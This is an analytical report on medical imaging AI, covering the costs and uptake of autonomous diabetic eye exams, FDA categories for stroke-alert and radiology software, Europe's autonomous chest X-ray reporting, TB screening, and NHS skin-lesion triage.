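A clinic has to buy a camera before it can earn any of this. The machine-written account gives a camera price of $14,000, a working life of five years, and 15 minutes of staff time per exam at 50 cents a minute. With the $25 software charge, each exam costs $32.50, excluding the camera. The private fees and those for Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, come from PayerPrice, a company that compares insurers' rates. Actual contracts may differ, so the table is only a rough guide.

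| Fee per exam | Left towards the camera | Exams needed to pay for it | Exams a year for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $51.74, the lowest average among four private insurers | $19.24 | 728 | 146 |
| $46.76, Medicare in 2026 | $14.26 | 982 | 196 |
| $45.68, Medicare in 2027 | $13.18 | 1,063 | 213 |
| $36.99, median of eight state Medicaid programmes | $4.49 | 3,119 | 624 |
| $28.42, Medicare in Kentucky in 2021 | Loses $4.08 | Never | Never |

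About 10.5 per cent of Americans have diagnosed diabetes, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. A family doctor with 2,000 patients would therefore have about 210 with diabetes, and somewhat more than half of them would be overdue for an eye exam. The label excludes those already diagnosed with retinopathy. One doctor could not find the 196 suitable patients a year needed at Medicare's rate without also testing those who already see an eye doctor, but a group of four or five doctors could.

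Community health centres treat many of the patients most likely to miss an eye exam, but Medicare and Medicaid generally pay them a flat amount per visit, so adding the exam to a visit brings in no extra money.

Clinics may get some money indirectly. Insurers are rated partly on the share of their diabetic members who have had an eye exam. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that the body that writes this measure changed it to count exams done by autonomous AI. An insurer that wants a better rating therefore has a reason to pay clinics a bonus or buy the cameras.

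### How many patients have had the exam

The most detailed count is in a JAMA Ophthalmology paper by a Stanford team, summarised by Hutton. The team searched the records of 62 American healthcare organisations and found 4,959,890 patients with diabetes between January 2019 and December 2023. Of these, 209,673 (4.2 per cent) had at least one of the types of retinal imaging the team tracked. A far larger share had an eye exam, because an eye doctor can examine a retina without photographing it.

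From 2021, when code 92229 began, the records include 154,136 cases of such imaging, of which only 3,440 (2.2 per cent) used the automated exam. The paper reports this as 0.09 per cent of all patients with diabetes. But 3,440 is 0.07 per cent of the five-year total, so the paper's percentage presumably leaves out patients who appear only in the earlier records. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, states that fewer than 5 per cent of diabetic patients had AI screening. That figure is for imaging of any kind, so it overstates the use of AI about fiftyfold.

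Use of automated screening barely grew, from 58 exams per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023. More than 80 per cent of the patients who had the exam lived in the South, which suggests that a few organisations accounted for most of the exams. The national rate could be higher or lower, because the database behind these figures is not a random sample and large health systems dominate it.

Manatt's more recent *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* counted 157,956 claims for AI services across all of Medicare in 2023, up from 4,135 in 2018. The retinal exam was among the five most used services over the period, but it ranked below AI analysis of ECGs, which reached almost 40,000 patients. So fewer than 40,000 of the more than 60 million people on Medicare could have had the retinal exam in its first three years.

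The maker of IDx-DR reports that over 1,000 clinics have installed it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, but many of those clinics may seldom use it.

### Whether patients complete screening and follow up

The ACCESS trial randomly assigned young people with diabetes to an automated exam during a clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that everyone in the first group completed screening, compared with 22 per cent of the second. The participants were under 22, too young for IDx-DR's original label. Much of the gain probably came from having a camera in the clinic, and photographs sent to a human reader might have raised completion just as much.

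An immediate result may matter more at the next step, when a patient with retinopathy has to see a specialist. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) describes a trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania. Among those with disease serious enough to refer, 35.9 per cent attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks after AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2 per cent after standard screening. This is the best evidence that the software changes what patients do, although nearly two-thirds of the AI-screened patients who needed a specialist had still not gone by then.

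The American evidence on follow-up is weaker. The Ophthalmologist's *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access* describes a Johns Hopkins comparison of 3,745 adults, some referred by a doctor as usual and others after an automated exam. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) presents the results as good news for African American patients and people on Medicaid. But patients who have just learned that a test found disease have a stronger reason to attend than patients sent for a routine check, so the two groups would probably have attended at different rates whether software or a person had read the photographs.

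The effect of AI screening on blindness has so far only been modelled. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes* estimates that 1,535 of every 100,000 patients would lose vision within five years if clinics offered AI screening, compared with 1,625 if patients had to see an eye doctor for the exam. That is about one case prevented for every 1,100 patients, and the estimate depends heavily on how many patients go for treatment.

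### Why so few clinics use it

By 2022 the automated exam had FDA authorisation, a national price and a maker willing to accept liability. No state required a specialist to sign the result, and no group of doctors stood to lose much. If rules on clearance, payment, liability and sign-off were the only obstacles, use should have grown quickly.

Accuracy is an unlikely explanation, at least when the photographs are good. Getting good photographs is harder than reading them accurately. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that photographs from nine primary care sites in a Temple University study were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. In Thailand, software rejected between 8 and 39 per cent of images in community screening, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Each unusable image takes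 up staff time and may still leave the patient needing a referral.

Grayson Armstrong, an ophthalmologist at Massachusetts Eye and Ear, says that many AI tools are expensive and that overwhelmed clinics often lack time to take the photographs (Steinzor and Armstrong, 2026, *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care*). But the director of operations at Tarzana Treatment Centers, a Californian drug-treatment provider, called the system "a godsend" (Norman, 2024, *As AI-based eye exams prove their worth, lessons for future tech emerge*). Billing also remains a nuisance. In May 2026, more than five years after the code took effect, the AMA was still answering questions about how to use it (CPT Assistant, 2026, *Coding Clarification*).

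These costs alone don't explain why, in the Stanford team's records, automated reading stayed flat between 2021 and 2023 while remote reading by humans rose by 185 per cent. Clinics that send photographs to a human reader also need a camera and someone to operate it, and Medicare pays less for that service. The most likely reason is that many organisations using remote reading employ their own eye doctors. They can keep the reading fee, avoid the software charge and have the reader look for glaucoma as well. A small clinic with no eye doctor has more use for the software but too few patients to pay for the camera.

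CAD spread in mammography even though Medicare's $19 add-on was less than half the $46.76 price of the retinal exam. Clinics earned the add-on on mammograms they were already taking, whereas a family practice offering the retinal exam has to start a new service, train its staff and fit another 15 minutes into the visit.

Scotland's public screening programme had solved most of these problems before it bought any software. It was already inviting people with diabetes to have their retinas photographed, so it had the cameras, the photographers and a steady supply of patients. Since the early 2010s, a program called iGradingM has sorted the photographs, filing those without signs of disease and passing the rest to human graders. As in Europe's public breast screening programmes, the health service pays the people who read the images, so it keeps the savings when they have fewer to read.

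England's screening programme has the same advantages. It has tested EyeArt on 30,405 screening visits, and the software identified 95.7 per cent of the patients who needed referral. Either programme can use automation to run its existing service with fewer graders. In America, the software's benefits must also justify the cost of setting up the service.

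## Stroke alerts and the FDA's categories for imaging software

Hospitals could add stroke-alert software to scans they were already taking, whereas family practices had to set up a new service before they could offer IDx-DR, the automated eye exam. The alerts also raised fewer legal difficulties, because they only prompt a specialist to look at a scan that a radiologist will read anyway, while IDx-DR gives a result that no doctor reviews. In 2018 the FDA created a category for such alerts, and its limits have influenced what companies sell to American radiologists since.

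### How Viz.ai's software detects a blocked artery

Many strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery in the brain. If the artery is large, a specialist may be able to pull the clot out through a catheter, a procedure called thrombectomy. Brain tissue dies while the patient waits, and the FDA cited research estimating that each minute saved before treatment gives a patient an average of 4.2 more days of healthy life.

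Normally a radiologist reads the CT angiogram, a scan in which injected dye shows the arteries, and phones a specialist about any blockage. Viz.ai's program, first called ContaCT and now Viz LVO, can alert the specialist while the scan is still waiting for the radiologist. According to the FDA's decision summary, republished by the consultancy Innolitics as *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc. · QAS · Feb 13, 2018 · Radiology*, the hospital's system automatically copies the scan to a server. The software rejects unusable scans, removes the skull from the image, finds the large arteries and measures how far the dye extends along them. If the dye-filled stretch is shorter than a fixed threshold of 60 millimetres, the software sends a notification to the specialist's phone.

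The specialist can preview a compressed copy on the phone but is supposed to open the full-quality images on a workstation before making any decision. The radiologist still reads every scan, whether or not the software sent an alert.

Viz.ai tested the program on 300 scans from two American sites, about half of which showed a blockage. It detected 87.8 per cent of the blockages and correctly raised no alert on 89.6 per cent of the other scans. Blockages are rarer in practice. If one scan in ten showed one, 1,000 scans would produce about 88 correct alerts, 94 false alarms and 12 missed blockages, so specialists would find no blockage in slightly more than half of the scans that triggered an alert.

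The company also compared how quickly the software and radiologists notified a specialist. It used 44 patients whose blockage the software caught and whose radiology report recorded when the specialist was told. Radiologists took 59 minutes after the scan on average, while the software took 7 and was faster for 42 of the 44. This probably overstates the benefit, because the software was timed in a test and only until it sent the alert, not until a specialist noticed it. The comparison also leaves out patients whose blockage the software missed. The FDA acknowledged that using this subset could introduce some bias but thought the difference was too large for that to matter.

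### Why the FDA considered an alert low-risk

The FDA worked through the four things that could happen to a scan.

| Scan | Software | Effect on the patient, according to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Blockage | Sends an alert | A specialist may become involved sooner |
| Blockage | Sends nothing | The radiologist reads the scan as usual |
| No blockage | Sends an alert | None; the specialist looks and disregards it |
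| No blockage | Sends nothing | None |

In every row, the patient does at least as well with the software as without it, so the FDA concluded that it posed no major risks. The agency authorised it through the De Novo route on 13 February 2018, 137 days after Viz.ai applied.

The conclusion depends on doctors working as they did before. If radiologists start putting off scans that have no alert, a patient whose blockage the software missed could wait longer than if the hospital had never bought it. The FDA listed a related risk, that alerts might push other patients down the queue, and relied on testing and labelling to control it, but a label is weak protection against a tired doctor taking the lack of an alert as reassurance.

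The label leaves medical decisions with the clinicians, so a radiologist who misses a blockage is as exposed to a lawsuit as before. The specialist may be more exposed, because the software records when it sent each alert. A patient's lawyer could hold an ignored alert against the specialist, much as Bernstein's mock jurors held the AI's correct flag against the radiologist. But it is unclear whether an alert the specialist never answered would create a duty of care to a stranger at another hospital.

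### What each category may do, and what it must prove

The FDA divides radiology software largely by what it shows the doctor. Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks possible findings, as the mammography software of the 1990s did. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) characterises a finding, for example by scoring how suspicious a lump looks. Computer-aided triage (CADt) alerts staff to urgent scans or reorders their reading queue. A fourth category, CADe/x, covers software that both detects and diagnoses.

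| Category | First or main step into the moderate-risk class | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| CADe | The FDA moved some products down from the high-risk class in January 2020 | Doctors detect more accurately with the software |
| CADx | De Novo authorisation of QuantX, July 2017 | Doctors diagnose more accurately with the software |
| CADt | De Novo authorisation of Viz.ai's alert, February 2018 | The software is accurate and gets urgent scans reviewed sooner |

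According to Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*, the change for CADe covered software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms and for lung nodules and tooth decay on X-rays. Makers of those products no longer needed premarket approval, but they also lost the protection from state lawsuits that comes with it.

The last column of the table explains much of CADt's appeal. The CADx rule, in Federal Register (2020), requires test results showing that the device "improves reader performance". Companies usually meet this requirement with a multi-reader study, in which a group of radiologists read the same scans with and without the software. That takes a lot of radiologists' time, and even accurate software can fail, because the radiologists may ignore it or make the same findings without it. Viz.ai did not have to run a reader study, since its software offered no diagnosis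 beyond the alert.

In return, the maker must accept strict limits. Under FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), a CADt product does not mark or highlight anything on the scan, direct the user to a particular spot, or remove a scan from the reading queue. A company whose program can locate a brain bleed can therefore sell it as CADt only if the program alerts the radiologist without showing the location.

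A reasonable argument for the rule is that a radiologist who doesn't know where to look has to examine the whole scan, which may reduce automation bias. But searching the whole scan can waste time in an emergency, and the rule applies even when a mark would help.

Other companies then used the category for less urgent work. CureMetrix obtained clearance for cmTriage, which sorts mammograms, with Viz.ai's stroke alert as the predicate, according to the FDA summary. A stroke patient can lose brain tissue in minutes, while a woman having a screening mammogram usually has no symptoms. Both products qualified for the category because they draw attention to a scan without interpreting it. Innolitics notes that cmTriage sends no alert, gives no diagnostic information and removes nothing from the radiologist's list.

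### Medicare's temporary add-on

Medicare normally pays a hospital one fixed amount for an inpatient stay, based on the patient's diagnosis and treatment. If the hospital buys stroke software, the cost comes out of that amount. To avoid discouraging innovation, CMS can grant a new technology add-on payment for a product that is new, expensive and substantially better for patients than what hospitals already use. The add-on generally lasts two to three years, after which the ordinary payment rates are supposed to reflect the new cost.

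From October 2020, CMS offered hospitals an add-on payment of up to $1,040 per patient for using Viz.ai's software, or 65 per cent of its estimated cost of $1,600. A hospital received the add-on only if the patient's stay cost it more than Medicare's normal payment, so it would have received nothing for many uses. The add-on has since expired. Harrison.ai, an Australian company that sells radiology software, reports in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that it has obtained the same kind of payment.

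The payment went to hospitals. Radiologists kept their usual reading fee and specialists earned nothing for answering an alert, so the payment neither gave doctors a direct reason to want the software nor threatened their income. Radiologists did have a direct reason to want CAD for mammograms, because they received a small fee for using it.

Large stroke centres had another financial reason to buy the software. They are paid for performing thrombectomies on patients sent by smaller hospitals, and a specialist who sees the scan early can arrange the transfer sooner. Viz.ai says that well over 1,000 hospitals use its software, but it sells products for several diseases, and the figure does not measure how often doctors act on the alerts. It is hard to tell how much of this growth came from the add-on, since faster care for patients and the income from transfers would have attracted hospitals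 anyway.

### Did patients get treated faster?

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial at four Houston stroke centres, published in 2023. The researchers switched on Viz.ai's alerts at one hospital after another, in random order, and compared treatment times before and after each switch. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by about 11 minutes. The alerts came with a group messaging system, so the trial tested both together.

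The trial's 11-minute saving is about a fifth of the 51-minute difference in Viz.ai's submission to the FDA. A specialist who hears about a blockage sooner may still have to wait for a procedure room, a team or an anaesthetist. At 4.2 days of healthy life per minute, the saving would be worth about 46 days per patient, a lot for software that costs little compared with a stroke. But that estimate is a projection from other research, and the trial was too small to show whether fewer patients ended up disabled.

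Before-and-after comparisons at individual hospitals have also found time savings, some larger. They are less reliable, because hospitals often reorganise their stroke teams when they buy alert software. Some of the difference may still be real. Patients who first arrive at a small hospital have to wait for a transfer, so an early alert could save them more time than it saved patients who went straight to a Houston stroke centre.

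### Harrison.ai's petition to skip review

Harrison.ai sells software that can look for more than 100 findings at once. In the United States it has nine FDA clearances, covering 13 uses on chest X-rays and head CT scans. One of its Annalise products for head injuries received clearance in 2023 as CADt only.

In October 2025 the company petitioned the FDA to let manufacturers with an earlier clearance sell further products without a new 510(k) review. The company argued that manufacturers often cut down what they offer American hospitals because the rules suit narrowly defined products, according to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

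Under the FDA's notice in Federal Register (2025), one CADt clearance would exempt a company's later CADt products, and one clearance for CADe, CADx or CADe/x would exempt its later products in all three of those categories. The company would have to train users and monitor the software after sale. The existing evidence requirements would stay, so a maker of CADx software would still need to show that doctors performed better with it. But the FDA would not check the results before hospitals began using the software.

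This would have favoured companies that already held clearances, including Harrison.ai. The FDA also had a deadline, because a petition of this kind is granted automatically if the agency does not respond within 180 days.

The two main radiology societies responded differently. The American College of Radiology (2026) neither endorsed nor opposed the petition, but listed ten changes the FDA should make if it granted the petition. Its members worried that the work of checking software would pass from the FDA and manufacturers to clinics, which would not be paid for it. A large hospital might be able to do the checking, but a small practice would have to trust the manufacturer.

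The College also pointed out that an exemption could create uncertainty about billing and liability. The AMA's criteria for a permanent billing code require FDA clearance where the law requires it. It was unclear how the AMA would treat an exempt device, or how courts would judge a doctor who relied on one.

The College partly agreed with Harrison.ai about reader studies. It suggested that the FDA could judge the software by its accuracy when tested alone, if only doctors qualified to read the images unaided could use it. CAD is a reason for caution, because its good test results did not carry over to ordinary clinics. Testing the software alone would show even less about how radiologists will use it than reader studies do.

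The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition. Its main concern was that radiology software can fail without anyone noticing, because the result looks like a normal scan when the software misses a tumour. It also argued that success with one product is weak evidence about the next, because software for mammograms and lung nodules is trained on different patients and different kinds of image. The society wanted the FDA to require predetermined change control plans instead of granting an exemption. Under such a plan, a maker describes updates in advance and can then release them without a new review.

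### The FDA's refusal

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Most of the more than 45 public comments had opposed it, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

The agency's strongest evidence came from its own records of 510(k) submissions. Over several years, it had put every submission for one type of CAD product on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of the companies that submitted them already had a clearance for another CAD product, so an earlier clearance did not show that a company could test its next product properly.

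In its reply, Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that if every submission runs into trouble, the FDA may be asking for the wrong evidence. The holds alone are not enough to settle this, and it would help to know how many products had real faults and how many needed only better paperwork. But the petition raised a narrower question, whether the FDA should treat past clearance as a sign of competence, and on that the FDA has the better argument.

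The FDA also rejected the idea that radiologists would notice when the software was wrong, because on a screening mammogram a doctor often cannot tell a correct mark from a false one without a biopsy. A radiologist signing off on the scan can disagree with the software, but often cannot know at the time whether the software is right. Viz.ai's authorisation avoids part of this problem because it relies on the radiologist to read the scan as usual, not to check the alert.

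The FDA's third objection was that Harrison.ai had treated CADe, CADx and CADe/x as similar enough for a clearance in one to count for the others. The agency said that testing whether software finds a lump is different from testing whether it correctly scores a lump that a doctor has already picked out. It suggested that companies use change control plans and talk to the agency early. Harrison.ai welcomed the plans but said that companies would still have to produce expensive evidence.

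### Does AI help with only 1 per cent of American radiology?

Harrison.ai says in its own petition that AI assists with around 1 per cent of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region.

Surveys give much higher figures, but they count the radiologists who use AI rather than the scans it assists with. About 30 per cent of respondents to a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology used AI in their practice. That could be consistent with AI assisting with only 1 per cent of scans, if 30 per cent of radiologists each used it on one scan in 30. Manatt's count of Medicare claims also suggests low use, although hospitals cannot bill separately for most radiology software, so claims would not show its use.

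The claim of one per cent is plausible for newer software but probably too low if older mammography software (CAD) also counts as AI. If mammograms make up even one in 20 American scans and radiologists still use CAD at close to its 2008 rate of 74 per cent, CAD alone would account for more than 3 per cent of scans.

The comparison with other countries is also uncertain. In a 2024 survey of European Society of Radiology members, 48 per cent said they used AI. That is higher than the American figure from four years earlier, but not many times higher. Radiologists interested in AI were probably more likely to answer either survey.

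Even if the 1 per cent figure is right, it does not prove that regulation causes the gap, as Harrison.ai concludes. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025, about one every working day. Clearance may well limit how much each product can do, as Harrison.ai's own 13 American uses suggest. But a practice also has to pay for the software, test it and monitor it, usually without extra income. Removing the FDA's review would not have changed that, and could have made the testing more expensive.

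### Software that reads alone or drafts the report

All of these categories keep a doctor in charge of interpreting the image. CADx rules leave the diagnosis to the user, and CADt rules make ordinary reading the default for every scan. A company selling software that clears X-rays without a radiologist, as some European hospitals now allow, would need a different authorisation, probably through a new De Novo category like the one the maker of IDx-DR sought for eye exams.

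Software that drafts a whole radiology report also fits the FDA's categories poorly, because a report covers everything on the scan rather than one defined finding. The newest drafting programs also use generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing from fixed outputs, and the FDA's list of authorised devices still includes no generative AI. Although the FDA has not settled how to regulate the technology, the American College of Radiology is already helping to run a project in which radiologists evaluate AI-written drafts.

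In August 2026, the FDA announced a discussion paper asking for advice on generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026). The agency is considering a grid with two scales, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). One scale measures how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures how much harm a wrong output could do.

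Viz.ai's alert does not use generative AI, but it shows why the grid could be hard to apply. Its recommendation that a specialist review a scan could count as information, or as directing an action in an emergency where mistakes have severe consequences. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the line between the two is not obvious and warns that makers may "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". Makers already have a reason to do this under CADt, because a company can avoid a reader study by hiding where its software found the problem.

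The FDA is considering an approach to testing the software that is modelled on how doctors qualify, though passing would not give it a medical licence. The software would first go through standard tests of knowledge and safety. The maker would then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, for instance by running it alongside doctors who do not see its output.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. This resembles Harrison.ai's proposal, except that the FDA would still review each product first. Lenz doubts that the agency will go far, because it has suggested similar trade-offs before and been reluctant to use them. Monitoring also costs money. Hospitals want developers to do it, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes extra monitoring that does not reflect a product's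 risk, according to Bettelheim.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, but new rules may be a long way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the paper does not explain how the grid relates to the FDA's existing risk classes or which software counts as a device at all. After a similar paper in 2019, formal guidance took years, but the FDA accepted the first change control plans in 2020. A company that wants to sell an autonomous X-ray reader may not have to wait for a new framework either. If the FDA authorises one through De Novo, the conditions it sets for that product will become the rules for its competitors, as happened with Viz.ai.

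## Chest X-rays and skin lesions read without a specialist

European hospitals have been able to buy software that clears chest X-rays without a radiologist since March 2022, when a Lithuanian company, Oxipit, obtained European certification for ChestLink. The software writes the report when it classifies an X-ray as normal. American hospitals cannot yet buy anything equivalent. ChestLink was the first AI approved to make diagnoses autonomously in radiology. The company's announcement, in DOTmed's *Oxipit awarded CE mark for first autonomous AI medical imaging application* (2022), extends that claim to all medical imaging, but IDx-DR had already been reading eye photographs autonomously for four years.

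Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI*, a consultancy's commentary, quotes the intended use of the ChestLink software. If ChestLink classifies an X-ray with confidence as showing nothing a doctor needs to act on, it generates a report and no radiologist reads the X-ray. A radiologist reads all the others as usual. The main danger is therefore that ChestLink clears an X-ray by mistake.

Europe puts medical devices into four main classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, according to how much harm they could do. Above the lowest class, a maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to check devices. Diagnostic software is generally in Class IIa, but it goes in IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient, and in III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. ChestLink is in Class IIb. Lunit's rival product, which scores abnormalities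 on chest X-rays, is in Class IIa, according to *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*.

### How many X-rays software can clear, and what it misses

Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial program on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals around Copenhagen. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* identifies the program as ChestLink. Three chest radiologists decided which X-rays were normal. ChestLink labeled as normal 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and, by mistake, 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. Only one of those 10 showed a critical abnormality.

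The hospitals' own reports had caught 72.3 per cent of the abnormal X-rays, against ChestLink's 99.1 per cent. That comparison overstates the software's advantage, because ChestLink reached 99.1 per cent by passing 1,399 of the 1,529 X-rays to a radiologist, including most of the normal ones. A radiologist has to reach a conclusion on every X-ray and may leave out findings that don't matter to the doctor who ordered it. At hospitals like these, ChestLink would save radiologists from reading about one X-ray in 12.

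ChestLink can clear a larger share of X-rays where more patients are healthy. At Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, about half of chest X-rays are normal, and a test on roughly 20,000 found that ChestLink could clear 15 to 20 per cent with 99.9 per cent sensitivity. Oxipit, which makes ChestLink, reports those figures in *Transforming radiology workflows*. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year and spends three to four minutes reading each, so ChestLink could save 170 to 310 hours a year.

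Other products have cleared a much larger share, but sometimes missed a lot of disease. The table uses the Danish results and counts from Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues' (2026) review of 11 studies, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*.

| Setting | X-rays | Share cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals, ChestLink | 1,529 | 8.5% | 10 of 1,100 |
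| Dutch hospitals, Lunit's program | 1,670 | 53.0% | 18 of 225 |
| Visa health checks, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 |
| Preventive checks, Russia | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 of 260,348 |
| Multi-site study, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 |

The Indian program cleared almost all the X-rays as normal and missed a third of the abnormal ones. Lunit's program missed 8 per cent of the abnormal X-rays, possibly in part because Lunit had not designed it to pick out normal ones.

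The Russian result looks best, but Vasilev's own team produced it, and the counts are odd. They show no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays, and 45 per cent of all X-rays as abnormal, although the review gives a usual range of 1 to 20 per cent. The team may have counted as abnormal every X-ray that the software did not clear. If so, the counts cannot show how many healthy people the software flagged.

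Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinics and that laws often hinder its use. The laws are a real obstacle, but the evidence that the technology is ready is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Only two of the 11 studies followed patients forward in time, and five had a high risk of bias.

### Why a European certificate is not enough

European certification lets a company sell a device, but each country decides who may issue a medical report. Leiden has ChestLink but does not let it report alone, because a physician must validate a result before anyone passes it on. Oxipit attributes this requirement to Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act. A radiologist has to open an X-ray to validate it, even if ChestLink has cleared it, so the software saves much less time.

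In England, radiation safety law requires a trained human to be responsible for evaluating an X-ray, and software may only support that person's decision, according to the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations*. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) likewise requires a named human author to review and approve anything AI contributes to a report. The College's *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced".

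In *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025), Oxipit's chief executive, Peter Corscadden, proposes getting round the law by having ChestLink write the report and a radiologist sign it, which he calls "a small price to pay". This is ordinary assistive AI if the radiologist reads the X-ray first, but if they sign without reading it, the signature formally meets the rule and protects nobody. The College's standard also says AI-generated reports should not imply scrutiny that never took place.

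Corscadden makes a stronger point about current practice, citing a College survey in which 33 per cent of British radiology departments either left certain scans without a report or used "auto-reporting", which enters standard text in place of a radiologist's reading. The College's standard lets a hospital delegate some X-rays to the doctor who ordered them, who must write an interpretation in the patient's notes. An orthopaedic surgeon is therefore allowed to be the only reader of an X-ray, while software is not, even if it would miss less.

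British hospitals have used similar software within these limits. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that two NHS trusts (the public bodies that run hospitals) adopted to identify normal X-rays. Although the title refers to autonomous reporting, the trusts deployed the program as decision support. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested Harrison.ai's Annalise software at five NHS sites in a silent trial, in which the results do not affect patients' care.

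Software that still needs a radiologist to read every scan has saved British radiology departments little work. In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 census, 69 per cent of departments used AI, while 56 per cent reported that it had no effect on workload and 37 per cent reported an increase.

The clearest example of routine autonomous use is in Lithuania, Oxipit's home country, where Kaunas City Polyclinic uses ChestLink for check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. The clinic takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year. People who come for a work check-up are mostly healthy, so ChestLink can clear more of their X-rays than it could in a Danish hospital. Four years after certification, wide use of ChestLink is hard to find. The Swedish imaging company Sectra (2026) completed its purchase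 of Oxipit in April, and it may be able to bring ChestLink to more hospitals because it already sells them imaging systems.

### Tuberculosis screening where there may be no reader

In 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB). The recommendation covers people aged 15 and over, both for screening and for deciding who needs a TB test. WHO made it conditional and rated the evidence as low certainty.

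The software gives each X-ray a score, and anyone who scores above a chosen threshold gets a laboratory test, usually on sputum. The laboratory makes the diagnosis, so a false alarm leads to an extra test rather than months of unnecessary treatment. People who score below the threshold generally go home without anyone looking at their X-ray.

WHO's minimum target for a test of this kind is to catch 90 per cent of people with TB and clear 70 per cent of those without it. Suppose a programme X-rays 10,000 people, of whom 100 have TB. Software that just met the target would send 3,060 people for a laboratory test, including 90 of those with TB, and miss the other 10. A lower threshold would find some of those 10 but require more laboratory tests. Scott (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer aided*, reports that software has matched or beaten expert readers in studies, but that nobody has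 settled the right threshold for screening whole communities, where TB is less common than among clinic patients. By setting one threshold for everyone it screens, a health programme in effect decides how many cases to miss.

The number of programmes using the software this way is hard to establish, but the market has certainly grown. WHO based its 2021 recommendation on three products, and by June 2025 it had approved six, with many others on sale, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

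Many places that need TB screening have few or no radiologists. Without software, chest X-rays there are read after a long delay or not at all, and using it takes no fee away from a doctor. Patients there are also less likely than American patients to sue if the software misses their TB.

### How DERM discharges patients

England allows software to discharge some patients with suspected skin cancer. Family doctors refer more than 650,000 people a year to the NHS's urgent skin cancer service there, and about 6 per cent of them have cancer. A 2021 report found only 659 consultant dermatologists working in the English NHS and 159 full-time posts vacant.

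DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, uses photographs to sort these patients. A trained assistant photographs the mole or patch through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone. The software then labels it as one of several cancers or pre-cancers, or as benign, and chooses the most serious label if more than one fits. An NHS dermatologist reviews the pictures of anything suspicious. If the label is benign, the patient can leave the urgent service without a doctor reviewing the pictures, and is told what changes to watch for.

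DERM is certified in the EU as Class III, the highest class. Skin Analytics' *DERM*, an entry in a government purchasing catalogue, lists it as Class IIa under Britain's system, which still follows older rules.

NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to pay for, at first recommended only more research. Its later guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), lets the NHS use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. A health professional must review the pictures of patients with black or brown skin, because the studies have included few such patients. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

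| Comparison | DERM: cancers caught | Doctors: cancers caught | DERM: non-cancers cleared | Doctors: non-cancers cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dermatologists viewing photographs | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| With dermatologists seeing patients in person | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

The differences in cancers caught are small enough to be due to chance, but neither study was designed to show that DERM was as good as a dermatologist. In the company's NHS records, DERM caught 97 per cent of cancers and 95 per cent of melanomas, the most dangerous common type. Those records covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 were assessed with a recent version of the software and had a known outcome.

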